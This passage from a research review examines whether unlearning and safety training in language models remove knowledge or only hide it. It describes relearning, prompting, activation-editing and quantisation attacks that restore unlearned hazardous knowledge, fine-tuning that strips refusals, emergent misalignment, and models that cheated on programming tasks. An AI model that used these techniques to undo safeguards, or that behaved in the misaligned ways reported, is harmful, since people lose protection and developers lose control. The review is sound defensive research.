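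Adding a large random vector to the activations drowns out the knowledge. Dang and colleagues also tried the opposite operation, which removes from the activations whatever lies along a chosen direction. Removing a random direction had little effect, and Zephyr still scored 50.2%. In a space of thousands of dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to that of any given concept, so removing it takes away almost nothing relevant. Their bound puts the chance that the overlap exceeds 0.1 (where 1 means the same direction) at less than three in a billion in 4,096 dimensions.

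### What the attacker holds

A relearning attack fine-tunes an unlearned model to recover the lost knowledge. Someone who has the whole forget set could do this easily, but would already have the knowledge. Attacks that use less of it are more worrying, and they also give better evidence of what the model kept.

In *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024) first gave the attacker part of the forget set. In one experiment, they made a small model forget ten made-up authors from TOFU, a collection of questions and answers about such authors. They chose one book by each author, set aside every question that mentioned it, fine-tuned the model on some of the other questions and asked for the missing titles. In another experiment, they fine-tuned a model that had unlearned the Harry Potter books on excerpts that never named Hermione Granger, then tested whether it could produce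 her name. Both attacks succeeded more than 70% of the time when the unlearning had been light. They worked less well after longer unlearning, and extra relearning did not always help.

Hu and colleagues then took models that had unlearned hazardous biology and hacking and gave them general public text on these topics, which did not contain the answers to any test question. In one example about influenza, another model rated the answer's relevance at 8 before unlearning, 1 after unlearning and 8 after relearning. This is weaker evidence than the missing book titles. The unlearned model had replied in garbled fragments, so some of the improvement came from restored fluency, and a relevant answer can still be wrong.

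Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, went further and used examples unrelated to the test questions. They compared RMU and NPO with refusal training by DPO, all on Zephyr, which scored 64.4% on the WMDP biology questions before any protection. They took the option with the highest probability as the model's answer, so a model could not pass simply by refusing. The table gives accuracy on these questions.

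| What the attacker does | RMU | NPO | Refusal training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks the questions normally | 29.9% | 29.5% | 27.9% |
| Fine-tunes on 5 forget-set examples | 62.4% | 47.4% | 57.3% |
| Fine-tunes on 10 retain-set examples | 61.6% | 52.7% | 57.0% |
| Puts an optimised prefix before the question | 53.9% | 46.0% | 49.0% |
| Cancels certain directions in the activations | 64.7% | 45.1% | 50.7% |
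| Deletes at most 2.4% of the weights | 54.0% | 40.4% | 50.4% |

Fine-tuning on the ten retain-set examples took very little compute and barely affected the model's general ability. With a thousand examples, accuracy returned to its original level for all three methods. Łucki and colleagues call these examples unrelated. That is a little strong, because the retain set includes general biology, but by design the examples do not overlap with the knowledge the test measures.

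The last two rows are the most convincing. Deleting weights or cancelling a direction in the activations adds no knowledge to the model, so any right answers this brings back must already have been in the weights. RMU was the easiest to undo this way, probably because it pushes activations in a particular direction, which an attacker can find and subtract.

An attacker who can only send prompts has fewer options, but can still use the optimised prefix, which recovered a good deal of the knowledge. Finding that prefix required access to the weights. Overall, the two unlearning methods gave little more protection than refusal training. NPO was somewhat more resistant to fine-tuning, while RMU did worse than refusal training against every attack in the table.

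### Separating recovery from reteaching

Relearning attacks have the usual problem that training on a fact may teach it again rather than recover it. Using very few examples reduces this problem but also weakens the attack.

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, test whether fine-tuning a model on some unlearned facts recovers others. They start with facts that are independent of one another, such as the years of unconnected events, and randomly split them into two groups, T and V. They unlearn both groups, fine-tune the model on T alone, and then test it on V.

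If the unlearning really removed the years in V from the weights, the model can only guess them, even after fine-tuning on T, because the year of one event doesn't reveal the year of an unconnected one. If the model answers correctly, the information must have survived in the weights. Fine-tuning on T can bring it out because the unlearning hid T and V in the same way, so undoing the hiding for one group tends to undo it for the other. Since T cannot teach V, the researchers can train on hundreds of facts without invalidating the test.

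Behind the test is a strict definition of removal. Let Y be the answer to a question, θ the trained weights and U the unlearning method. U has removed the answer if

I(U(θ); Y) = 0,

where I is mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another. Deeb and Roger's example is the founding of the World Health Organization in 1948. If it had been founded in 1949 instead, the weights after successful unlearning should not be predictably different.

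They tested RMU, gradient difference and training on wrong answers, mostly on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, with 628 facts in T and 157 in V. They unlearned the facts as ordinary prose but trained and tested with multiple-choice questions. Their measure was

recovery rate = (accuracy on V of the unlearned model after training on T) / (accuracy on V of the original model after the same training).

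For knowledge learned in pretraining, the recovery rate was at least 88% for every method, as long as unlearning had left the model's other abilities largely intact. Stronger unlearning did little to prevent recovery. Even when RMU was strong enough to reduce retain-set accuracy to 25%, fine-tuning brought back most of the years.

The results differed for random birthdays that the researchers had taught the model by fine-tuning. RMU still had a high recovery rate, but the other two methods were below 35%. A control model that had never seen the birthdays reached at most 31.2% on V after training on T. If the original model gets nearly every birthday right, a model with no prior knowledge of them would show a recovery rate of a little over 31%. These two simple methods therefore came close to actually removing facts that the model had learned recently and superficially, so benchmarks built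 on invented facts, including TOFU, may make unlearning look more effective than it is for knowledge from pretraining.

A model can also pass the test without having lost anything. If it hides each fact in a separate part of the network, revealing T may not help recover V. Deeb and Roger tried a mild version by training a model to hide particular people's birthdays while still giving other people's. Fine-tuning quickly raised its accuracy on the hidden birthdays from 35% to 83%, although naturally hidden facts may behave differently. The method also needs independent facts, so it doesn't work for a skill such as programming, where practice on some problems helps with the rest.

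### Does unrelated data restore knowledge?

Published results conflict on how much relearning depends on using text related to the forgotten topic. Łucki and colleagues recovered most of the lost accuracy with ten examples from outside the forget set. In BLUR, a 2025 benchmark, relearning worked best with text on the forgotten topic, less well with loosely related text and worst with filler.

Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, found a flaw in that comparison. The three sets of text differed in size, and each model trained on its whole set once, so models with more text trained for more steps. Recovery also rose and fell during training, so a single measurement at the end could miss the peak. When Yoon and colleagues gave every model the same number of steps and took its best score, most of the advantage of related text disappeared. For the Harry Potter books,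 even "Lorem ipsum" filler worked about as well as text about Harry Potter. Taking the best score favours the attacker, but a real attacker could do the same.

They argue that the form of the sentences matters more than their topic. To compare forms, they counted the single-character edits d needed to turn one sentence into another:

Sim(s₁, s₂) = 1 − d(s₁, s₂) / max(|s₁|, |s₂|).

They tested this on TOFU with a model that had unlearned ten fictional authors. The test questions gave an author's birthplace and date of birth and asked for the full name. One relearning set asked other questions about the same authors. The other asked for the full names of different authors, in nearly the same words as the test (average similarity 0.45, against 0.23 for the first set). Training on the second set consistently recovered more names. At one stage of gradient ascent, training on the first set recovered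 none, even though its questions contained the names the model had to produce. A few updates on the second set restored those names, although none of them appeared in it.

This suggests that the unlearning had mostly blocked a way of answering a certain kind of question, and that practice with similar questions unblocked it. This explanation also fits Deeb and Roger's results, since their training facts had the same format as the test facts and had gone through the same unlearning. Yoon and colleagues found that rewording the forget set in many ways before unlearning made relearning much less effective. Rewording is unlikely to be a complete solution, though. Singh and colleagues used five rewordings of every question, but after unlearning with gradient difference, fine-tuning on general-knowledge questions still raised accuracy on the forgotten facts from 2% to 51%.

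In the same experiment, the figure for RMU rose only from 12% to 14%, although RMU had been the easiest method to reverse in the tests by Łucki and colleagues. The two groups used different models and different knowledge, and Singh and colleagues' version of RMU had done more damage, lowering MMLU from 59.6% to 49.6%. Knowing which method was used is therefore a poor guide to how well a particular model will resist recovery of the knowledge.

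Xu and colleagues' results help explain the disagreement. With relearning sets of equal size, the forget set restored performance fastest, while retain-set and unrelated data worked more slowly. Unrelated data can therefore often restore unlearned knowledge, but an attacker usually needs more of it. The amount depends on the method and strength of the unlearning and on how closely the data resemble the attacker's questions. For common methods, a developer can't rely on a lack of hazardous text to train on to stop attackers.

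### Prompts and lower precision

Researchers also disagree about whether an attacker needs to fine-tune. Singh and colleagues asked the model each question about unlearned facts in 15 wordings, both alone and after three solved questions on topics it had not unlearned. They counted a fact as remembered if any attempt produced it. Compared with asking once, this raised measured accuracy by 43 percentage points for one RMU model and by 31 points for the original model, so much of the increase came from trying more wordings. Lucky guesses can explain very little of the increase, because the answers were names, dates and places.

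Similar leaks occur in models that process images. In *On the Robustness of Machine Unlearning for Vision-Language Models*, Lin, Jia and colleagues (2026) made a model forget the faces of three celebrities. One of their attacks only adds hints about the person to the prompt, without giving the name. The other two fine-tune the model, one on images from the same source as the forget set and the other on images from a different source. The researchers conclude that many unlearning methods hide the knowledge instead of removing it.

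Some recovery methods fail after stronger or more destructive unlearning. Xu and colleagues found that adversarial prompts and five worked examples from the forget set did not help models whose general performance had collapsed, although fine-tuning could still restore them. *BLADE* presents a method that stops raising the model's uncertainty about each word once that uncertainty is high enough. On TOFU, the method held up well against rewording, jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round safeguards) and automatically optimised prompts. Fine-tuning on the original forget data still weakened it, and Toufikuzzaman and colleagues suspect this is because their training goes only just far enough to remove the traces from the output.

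Prompts can only elicit knowledge that the damaged or redirected model can still access, whereas fine-tuning can restore lost access. If prompts recover the knowledge, then the knowledge has survived unlearning, but if they fail, someone with the weights might still be able to recover it. Some early attempts failed only because the attacks were weak. Researchers had reported that optimised prompts did not work on RMU, but Łucki and colleagues got them to work by adapting them to how RMU operates.

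Quantisation, a routine way to make a model smaller and cheaper to run, rounds each weight so that it can be stored with fewer bits. This can reverse unlearning. If a weight was 0.312 before unlearning and 0.318 afterwards, and the compressed model can only store multiples of 0.05, both values become 0.30 and the change is lost. Earlier work had used quantisation to recover knowledge from models unlearned with several methods. Xu and colleagues could not do so with their collapsed models, and Singh and colleagues recovered nothing from their own method at either 8-bit or 4-bit precision. These models probably resisted because unlearning had changed their weights by more than rounding could erase. An attacker loses nothing by trying quantisation, and a user who only wants to save memory could undo weak unlearning by accident.

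### Irreversible forgetting and broken models

Xu and colleagues sort the possible outcomes of unlearning by two properties. Let E(θ, S) be a model's score on a set of tasks S. After unlearning, the score has dropped by

Δ_u(S) = E(θ₀, S) − E(θ_u, S),

and after relearning, it is still below the original by

Δ_r(S) = E(θ₀, S) − E(θ_r, S).

Forgetting is *catastrophic* if Δ_u is large for the retained tasks as well as the forgotten ones. It is *reversible* if Δ_r is close to zero for the forgotten tasks. Developers want forgetting to be irreversible but not catastrophic.

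A single round of unlearning mostly caused forgetting that was reversible and not catastrophic. With one method, the 6-billion-parameter model Yi fell from 78.9% to 71.0% on the forget set, and one training pass through that set brought it back to about 77%. This recovery alone doesn't rule out reteaching, because the attacker trained on the same data the model had unlearned. The model's internal representations had hardly changed, which is better evidence that the knowledge was still there. After up to 100 unlearning requests in a row, some models collapsed on everything and then recovered fully, while others did not recover. One case seemed to be both targeted and irreversible. "Irreversible" here means that brief fine-tuning on limited data did not restore the score, though a larger budget might have.

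If a model has collapsed, it can look as if it resists relearning. Ataee and Triantafillou's framework, TRIAGE, helps to detect this by measuring how unlearning changes a model's sensitivity to different texts. For each weight i, they compute

F_i = average of (∂loss/∂θ_i)² over a set of texts,

which is large when a small change in that weight would strongly affect the model's predictions. They then compare these values before and after unlearning on three kinds of text: the forgotten topic, neighbouring topics that the model should keep, and general text. For RMU on an 8-billion-parameter Llama, the values changed by 7.1%, 6.0% and 0.2% respectively, so the effect stayed near the topic but spread to its neighbours. For gradient ascent, they changed by 4.2%, 6.9% and 15.3%, most of all on text that had nothing to do with the topic.

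When the researchers ran the same relearning attack on 11 unlearned versions of this model, three groups emerged.

| Effect of the unlearning | Methods | Accuracy regained (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Almost no change | Three methods that left the model as it was | −0.2 to 0.6 |
| Change mainly in and around the topic | RMU and a variant, NPO and a variant, DPO | 6 to 30 |
| Damage throughout the model | Gradient ascent, gradient difference and one other | 0 to 1.2 |

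A low score after relearning is meaningful only if the model had forgotten the material and still works otherwise. Gradient ascent regained far less than RMU's 27 points, but the last column alone doesn't show that it resists relearning better. The models in the top row regained nothing because they had never forgotten anything, and those in the bottom row had also lost much of their general ability.

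Even then, collapse does not prove that the knowledge is gone. Some of the collapsed models that Xu and colleagues studied recovered completely, so Ataee and Triantafillou's attack may have been too small to repair theirs. Large internal changes don't prove removal either. Among the 11 versions, those that had changed more on the forgotten topic tended to regain more (a rank correlation of 0.65). The groups also don't hold for every model, since RMU left a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model almost unchanged.

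### The strongest counter-evidence

The most serious challenge to the idea that unlearning only hides knowledge is JensUn, the method that Singh and colleagues developed. It trains the model to answer forget-set questions with a fixed phrase, "No idea", and to keep its original output probabilities on the retain set. For both, it uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures the distance between two probability distributions P and Q by comparing each with their average M:

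JSD(P‖Q) = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M).

Unlike the loss in gradient ascent, this loss is bounded, and its gradient is small at the start of training. If q is the probability that the model gives to the next word of "No idea", the total size of the gradient at the output is q(1 − q) · log((1 + q)/q), compared with 2(1 − q) for the usual KL loss. At q = 0.001, these are about 0.007 and 2. The usual loss therefore changes the model sharply at the start, before the retain loss has any effect, and the model never fully recovers from the damage. JensUn avoids this and can train for longer.

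The 100 facts came from five topics, including the Salem witch trials and the 1883 eruption of Krakatoa. Before unlearning, the 3-billion-parameter Llama could give 76% of the answers under at least one wording of the question. Afterwards it gave none, while its MMLU score fell only from 59.6% to 57.7% and its general answers remained about as good as the original model's. Only 4.2% of its replies to questions on related topics were refusals or degenerate text. These results rule out the kind of collapse that TRIAGE detects.

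Singh and colleagues then fine-tuned the unlearned model on the forget-set questions from two of the five topics and tested it on the other three, much as Deeb and Roger did with T and V. The model correctly answered 3 of the 60 held-out questions after 200 steps, 8 after 600 and 9 after 1,000. The original model would have answered about 46 if its 76% accuracy held for these topics. In a second test, they made the model unlearn the Salem topic and then trained it on up to half of the topic's 20 questions, but it recovered at most one of the held-out answers.

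These numbers are much lower than those Deeb and Roger found for knowledge from pretraining, but JensUn did not always work this well. Fine-tuning on the retain set raised scores from 0% to 23% after 200 steps of unlearning, but only from 1% to 3% after 400 steps. JensUn was also less effective at unlearning 20 famous people at once than ten, leaving accuracy on direct questions about them at 16.9% rather than 6.1%.

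Nine correct answers out of 60 could mean that some knowledge survived, or that the model could work out a few answers from general knowledge. To help distinguish these, researchers could give the same training on two topics to a control, a comparable model whose developers filtered all five topics out of its training data. If the control also answered about nine of the other 60 questions correctly, the result would fit removal, but a score of zero would mean that JensUn had left some knowledge in the model. The comparison would need more questions, because nine out of 60 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 8% to 26%.

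Researchers could also measure relearning by teaching both models the held-out facts directly and comparing how quickly they learn, or how much information each takes in, as measured by Excess Description Length. If the unlearned model learns noticeably faster or takes in noticeably less information, it still holds part of the knowledge, even if it failed every test after training on other facts.

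The attack also has to be strong enough to find hidden knowledge. JensUn trains on each fact separately, so it might also hide each one separately, and then training on two topics would not reveal the other three. Researchers could check for this by running the same attack on a model known to hide these facts one by one. If the attack recovers the facts from that model but not from the JensUn model, that is good evidence that JensUn removed them. Researchers would also need to try attacks designed around the "No idea" response, including the changes to activations that undid RMU. They would need to choose training settings that favour the attacker and use a broader set of attacks, like those in tampering benchmarks.

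Deeb and Roger's definition suggests a more direct test. Researchers could train pairs of models that differ only in one invented fact, apply JensUn to both, and see whether any method can identify from the weights which model learned which version. The test would be convincing only if the invented facts were part of pretraining, because facts added later by fine-tuning seem to be easier to remove. It would also have to cover knowledge that more closely resembles hazardous knowledge. Someone can forget when Krakatoa erupted without losing any other geology, but much of what makes a pathogen dangerous follows from biology that a useful model needs to keep.

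## How safe behaviour is lost and revived

Ordinary safety training, unlike unlearning, doesn't try to remove knowledge, and the refusals it teaches are easy to undo. Guo and colleagues build on two earlier findings. In 2023, Qi and colleagues showed that fine-tuning on a few examples can undo refusals, even if the examples are harmless. In 2024, Arditi and colleagues traced refusal to a single direction in a model's activations.

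### How refusals break

During pretraining, a model forms internal representations of harmful content. Safety training then connects those representations to refusal, a connection that Guo and colleagues call routing. They argue that fine-tuning on harmless data disturbs this routing but leaves the model's ability to recognise harmful requests largely intact.

A more common explanation is that certain training examples conflict with safety by pushing the weights in the same direction as harmful examples would. Such conflict can make the loss of safety worse, but models can stop refusing harmful requests even when there is little of it. Guo and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning on the 100 harmless examples that conflicted least. In one Llama model, the attack success rate still rose from 0% to 54.2%, compared with 83.0% for randomly chosen examples. When they ranked the examples by another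 method, the least conflicting ones sometimes weakened safety more than random ones did.

More safety training helped only to some extent. The 85.7% rate came from a Llama model trained on 256 extra safety examples. A version trained on about 10,000 had a rate of 59.6% after the same harmless fine-tuning. On a separate test, this version handled 90.5% of harmful prompts safely before the fine-tuning and 47.0% afterwards, which is close to the 44.8% measured before any extra safety training.

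The Llama models also lost other abilities. In the worst case, 100 examples lowered the MMLU score from 63.1% to 47.2%. The Qwen models are better evidence that a model can stop refusing while keeping most of its other abilities. One of them lost only three points on MMLU while its attack success rate rose from 0% to 72.4%.

To find out where refusals break, Guo and colleagues measured how sensitive they are to small changes in the weights. Let g be the gradient of the log-probability of a refusal, and let F be the average of ggᵀ over a set of harmful requests. If the weights change by a small amount Δθ, the model's refusal behaviour changes by roughly

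½ · Δθᵀ F Δθ.

The largest eigenvalue λ of F measures how sensitive the behaviour is in the worst direction, where a step of length a changes the behaviour by ½λa². Safety training reduced λ by a factor of about 100 in most layers. After the harmless fine-tuning, λ rose again near the output, by a factor of 11.2 in one part of the last layer. In a comparable experiment on science questions, λ rose there by a factor of only 1.2.

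This sensitivity may not cause the failure. The gradient g is small when the model gives a refusal a probability close to 1, and it grows as that probability falls. The rise in λ could therefore result from the loss of refusals, although it would still suggest that the change is greatest near the output.

Guo and colleagues also decoded the activations at each layer into words, as if that layer were the last. At layer ℓ, they compared the scores z_ℓ of words that typically begin a refusal with those of words that begin a compliant answer:

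m_ℓ = max z_ℓ(refusal words) − max z_ℓ(compliance words).

In the safe model, m_ℓ became positive in the layers near the output, so the model refused. The fine-tuned model still had a tendency to refuse, but its tendency to comply was stronger. Its refusal score rose through the middle and late layers, but its compliance score rose earlier and went higher.

Finally, they swapped activations between the two models. They gave both models the same harmful request, copied the safe model's activations at one layer into the fine-tuned model, and measured how far this moved the final value of m towards that of the safe model:

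effect = (m_swapped − m_tuned) / (m_safe − m_tuned).

A swap at the last layer restored 96.9% of the difference, and the reverse swap made the safe model favour compliance. These results are weak evidence of where the damage is, because the activations at the last layer almost determine the next word, and copying them should carry the refusal over in any case. Swaps at earlier layers are more informative. They had a weaker effect, which means that the later layers of the fine-tuned model often failed to turn the safe model's activations into a refusal, as one would expect if the damage is mostly in those layers.

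### Reviving refusals with few examples or none

If the model still recognises harm, restoring refusals should take much less training than teaching them from scratch. Ten safety examples undid the effect of training on 100 harmless ones, and 50 were enough to undo the effect of 5,000.

By then, the fully fine-tuned Llama models scored only about 28% to 31% on MMLU, where guessing gives 25%. The safety examples brought back refusals but very little of the lost knowledge. One Llama model and one Qwen model also lost more than ten points of accuracy on a set of yes-or-no questions during the recovery. Some of the revived caution may therefore be indiscriminate.

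Guo and colleagues also revived refusals without further training. When they made the worst-affected Llama model begin its answers with a fixed apology, the attack success rate fell from 85.7% to 34.9%. They argue that the model must have kept its knowledge about safety, because a few words of apology contain none.

Another possible explanation is that a refusal is the natural way to continue a text that begins with an apology, so the model might also refuse a harmless request if its answer started that way. Trying the same opening on harmless requests would show how much recognition of harm is involved. The amount of safety training does seem to matter. In the version with about 10,000 safety examples, the apology cut the rate from 59.6% to 2.1%, a much larger proportional reduction.

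### Reasoning models that stopped refusing

Developers often train a general model further to make it good at reasoning, medicine or finance, but this tends to make it less safe. In *Finding and Reactivating Post-Trained LLMs' Hidden Safety Mechanisms*, Li, Si and colleagues (2026) argue that the new skill masks the old safety behaviour. They mainly studied four models trained to write out long chains of reasoning before answering.

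Simple changes to the prompt, such as a reminder to be responsible, made two of these models safer. In one of them, the share of harmful answers on a standard test fell from 33% to between 17% and 27%, but its score on grade-school maths also fell, from 88% to between 75% and 81%. This suggested a trade-off between reasoning and safety.

To test the idea, Li and colleagues removed connections that mattered for reasoning but not for safe answers. They scored the importance of each connection as

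S = |W| · ‖X‖₂,

where W is its weight and ‖X‖₂ is the strength of the signal that reaches it. They removed those that scored high on reasoning problems, unless they also scored high on a set of safety examples. The models became clearly safer, whereas removing 20% of the connections at random made no difference.

A model that has lost its reasoning is of little use, so Li and colleagues treated the cut-down version as a guide. They trained a small add-on to the full model with the loss

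L = α · [(1 − t/2T) · L_align + (t/2T) · L_retain],

where t is the current training step, T is the total number of steps and α sets the overall scale. L_align is low when the model's activations on harmful requests match those of the cut-down version. L_retain is low when its activations on ordinary reasoning problems stay as they were. Training starts with safety alone and ends with equal weight on both. It uses harmful requests but no model answers to them, so it doesn't show the model what a good refusal looks like.

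| Reasoning model | Harmful answers, before and after | Grade-school maths, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-based, 8 billion parameters | 33% → 0% | 88% → 87% |
| Qwen-based, 7 billion | 45% → 1% | 92% → 91% |
| OpenThinker, 7 billion | 43% → 0% | 93% → 91% |
| Qwen-based, 14 billion | 23% → 0% | 94% → 94% |

The method also worked on models other than reasoning models. It cut harmful answers from 66% to 6% in a medical model and from 47% to 3% in a financial one. The medical model's score on medical exam questions dropped by three points. The reasoning models refused 3% to 4% of harmless requests, up from 2% to 3%.

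For comparison, Li and colleagues trained the reasoning models on about 50,000 worked examples of safe reasoning. This took more than ten times as much computation, yet 7% to 27% of the models' answers were still harmful, and their maths scores fell by 13 to 25 points. If the models had really lost their safety behaviour, training on these examples should have worked better than pointing them back to their own activations.

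Two details weaken the case somewhat. First, Li and colleagues chose how much to remove using results on the same safety test that the table reports, and took their safety examples from another of their tests. However, harmful answers also fell on a third test, from between 8% and 27% to between 2% and 5%. Second, the paper mentions that three of the four models did not start from fully safety-trained ones, so whatever the method revived in them may have come from pretraining or from the reasoning examples. OpenThinker is the clearest case of dormant safety training, because its developers built it on a model that already refused harmful requests.

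### Copying back part of the original model

A developer who still has the original safe model can use it for the repair. Yang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Alleviating the Fear of Losing Alignment in LLM Fine-tuning*, first confirmed that refusal depends on directions in a model's activations. They averaged the activations for harmful requests and for harmless ones, then shifted the activations on new harmful requests away from the harmful average and towards the harmless one. This needs access to the weights but no training. In five models, the share of harmful answers rose from 0–12% to 45–82%.

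Their repair works in the opposite direction. It compares the average activation on 256 harmful requests in the fine-tuned model with that in the original, and computes how each weight should change to bring the two closer together. Let w_f be a weight in the fine-tuned model, w its original value, and G the gradient of the mismatch with respect to w_f. The weight becomes a candidate for resetting to w if

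G · (w_f − w) > 0,

which means that reducing the mismatch would move the weight towards its original value anyway. The method resets only the 0.2% of candidates with the largest gradients, then repeats the process for up to 20 rounds. If performance on the new task suffers, it can undo some of the changes.

Yang and colleagues tried this on 125 fine-tuned models, one for each combination of five original models, five tasks and five levels of contamination with harmful examples. On average, the share of harmful answers fell from 33.25% to 1.74%, and performance on the new tasks fell by 2.93%.

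A company that offers fine-tuning could run such a repair on every customer's model. Filtering the customer's data is not enough. The best of five filters missed 392 of 1,500 harmful examples, and these were enough to raise the share of harmful answers to between 26% and 51% in three of the models. Someone who holds the weights and wants harmful answers would skip the repair, so open-weight models need safeguards that resist tampering.

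Recovery through copied weights is weaker evidence of latent safety than the ten examples or the apology, because the weights come from outside the damaged model and could be supplying something it had lost. But the method changes so few weights that most of what produces refusals was probably still in place.

### Emergent misalignment

A model that has lost its refusals helps people who ask for something harmful, whereas a model with emergent misalignment gives malicious answers to harmless questions. Betley and colleagues discovered emergent misalignment in 2025 when they fine-tuned GPT-4o to answer programming tasks with insecure code. The model then praised Nazis and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to programming.

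Loss of refusals and emergent misalignment are different failures. Guo and colleagues' models lost their refusals after harmless training, which does not usually cause emergent misalignment. When Rao and Gong's group at the University of Maryland made a model emergently misaligned, its results on a standard test of harmful requests changed little.

OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) found the effect in many more settings. Training GPT-4o on bad advice about health, law, car maintenance or any of several other subjects made it broadly misaligned, while training it on correct advice about the same subjects did not. Reinforcement learning that rewarded wrong answers had the same effect on a reasoning model. A reward contains so little information that the model can hardly have learned a whole malicious character from it. Wang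 and colleagues suggest that the training activates something the model already represents.

They looked for it with a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. They trained it on pretraining text, so the features it found did not come from the bad advice. Of 2.1 million features, they selected the 1,000 that had become most active in the misaligned models. They then strengthened each one and observed how the model's behaviour changed.

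Ten features had an especially strong effect. The strongest, called the "toxic persona", responds to quotations from morally questionable characters in the pretraining text. Several others respond to sarcasm and satire. Strengthening the toxic persona made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it made the misaligned models behave better. The size of the increase in this feature's activity alone also distinguished every misaligned model in the main experiments from every aligned one.

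According to this account, a model learns to imitate many characters in pretraining, including malicious ones. Fine-tuning on bad advice strengthens the malicious characters because they make such advice more likely, and this also brings out the rest of their behaviour. The toxic persona is then a latent disposition that narrow training revives. It can also be partly active without visible effect. When only 5% of the training examples were bad, the feature was already more active, although the model gave no misaligned answers in the tests.

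Wang and colleagues fine-tuned a model that had become misaligned through insecure code on just 120 examples of secure code, and its misalignment score fell to 0.1%, which reflected a single ambiguous answer. Using the same amount of correct health advice instead, an unrelated subject, lowered the score to 0.5%. On a broader set of tests, some bad behaviours did not fully return to their original level. The model that received health advice also remained more likely to write insecure code than the one that received secure code. Unrelated good examples seem mainly to suppress the broad misbehaviour, while examples from the original subject also correct the narrow habit behind it.

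### A malicious persona or a return to the base model

*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (Giordani, 2025) proposes that training on insecure code erodes the effects of post-training, so that the model returns to how it behaved after pretraining rather than developing anything new. This resembles the elasticity theory that models tend to revert towards their pretraining.

Giordani compared three versions of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model: the base model, the aligned model, and the aligned model after fine-tuning on insecure code. The base and misaligned versions gave similar probabilities to an unethical answer, while the aligned version made it much less likely. To look inside the models, Giordani defined an alignment direction at each layer ℓ,

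v_ℓ = μ_ℓ(aligned) − μ_ℓ(base),

where μ_ℓ is the average activation on the insecure-code examples. Along this direction, the misaligned model stayed close to the aligned one in the early layers and drifted towards the base model in the deeper ones.

Such a measurement can show whether a model has moved back towards the base model, but not whether it has also moved in another direction. A model could lose some of its alignment and become malicious at the same time, and measuring along v_ℓ would reveal only the loss of alignment.

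Giordani also suggests why training on a narrow subject has such broad effects. Alignment changes the model's activations on insecure code and on toxic text, and one of the main directions of change is very similar in both cases. If the same internal mechanism suppresses both kinds of output, training that weakens it for code would also weaken it for toxic text.

The strongest evidence against simple reversion comes from Wang and colleagues' experiments on a version of GPT-4o that had no safety training and had learned to answer every request. It had a few narrow problems at first but was not broadly misaligned. When they fine-tuned it on bad advice, it became about as misaligned as the ordinary version did. Since this model had no safety training, losing such training can't be the whole explanation.

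Bad advice might still cause reversion by wearing away the model's post-training as a helpful assistant, but then it is hard to see why correct advice leaves the model aligned. Giordani argues that a model responds to the intention behind its training examples. Insecure code that a user requested for teaching produced different gradients from the same code given without warning. Giordani reports that the two sets of gradients often pointed in opposite directions. However, the comparison first subtracts the average gradient, which tends to make any two distinct groups look opposed, so it is safer to conclude only that the gradients differ.

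Both accounts hold that the malicious behaviour comes largely from pretraining and that post-training only holds it back, which is the most important point for attackers and defenders. They differ on how fine-tuning releases it. The persona account better explains why the content of the training data matters so much, and Giordani's measurements suggest that fine-tuning also erodes some of the alignment.

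### Whether realigned models stay aligned

A model can pass the usual tests after realignment and still misbehave in other situations. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code and then on up to 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless and honest conversation. The model then gave almost no misaligned answers to ordinary questions. But when the prompt also asked for the answer in a format resembling the coding tasks, 0.41% of its answers were misaligned, about ten times the rate without that request.

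With eight questions, 100 answers to each and three trained models, 0.41% is about ten answers out of 2,400, and most of them came from two of the questions. The 10,000 examples removed nearly all of the visible misbehaviour. But the original GPT-4o gave no such answers, and the misaligned ones were about general subjects, not code, so the broad disposition had survived.

Mixing good and bad examples in the same training set left much more misaligned behaviour behind. When 20% of the examples were insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 22.3% of the time under the coding prompt. Without the prompt, the rate stayed below 0.4%, even when 90% of the examples were insecure code. In another experiment, the recipes for fish dishes were dangerous and all the others were safe. When 20% of the recipes were for fish, GPT-4o answered general questions normally but gave misaligned answers to up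 to 8.7% of questions that mentioned fishing or the sea.

Dubiński and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning both shifts a model's general tendencies and teaches it to behave differently in contexts that resemble the training data. Good examples correct the general shift more easily than the context-specific behaviour, because they seldom include those contexts. A developer who doesn't know what the bad data looked like is unlikely to guess which prompts to test.

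Much more misalignment can remain when the training is more realistic. Dubiński and colleagues cite work at Anthropic on models that became more broadly misaligned after learning to cheat on programming tasks. Safety training on chat-like prompts eliminated the misalignment in chat-like tests, but up to 70% of it remained in some tests where the model used tools to carry out tasks.

In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) tested whether realignment lasts through further training. They fine-tuned a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. At first, the results looked good for defenders, because forty safe examples were enough to realign the model and it stayed aligned through the second round of risky advice.

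The safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When Rao and colleagues shortened the safe answers to match, the model's resistance disappeared, and risky advice made it misaligned again. They saw similar trends with medical advice. They also report that the very rapid realignment largely disappeared with matched lengths, though their detailed results mainly concern the model becoming misaligned a second time.

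The study covers one base model and measures misalignment with eight questions, so it doesn't show that all quick realignment depends on length. Wang and colleagues used a different model and different data, and their finding that health advice can realign a model trained on insecure code may well be correct. But anyone who reports that a few examples revived safe behaviour should check that those examples differ from the harmful ones only in being safe.

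Rao and colleagues also found no reliable internal sign of the change. Earlier work had linked the start of emergent misalignment to a sudden turn in the direction of the weight updates, but Rao and colleagues saw such turns throughout training, whether the model was becoming more or less aligned.

Realignment can therefore leave the misalignment latent in two ways. A prompt that resembles the bad training data may bring out some of it, and renewed fine-tuning may bring back all of it. The second is less surprising, since harmful fine-tuning can also misalign a model that has never been misaligned. To show that the model's history matters, one would have to compare how many examples it takes to misalign a realigned model with how many it takes for a model that was never misaligned.

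### Misbehaviour behind a switch

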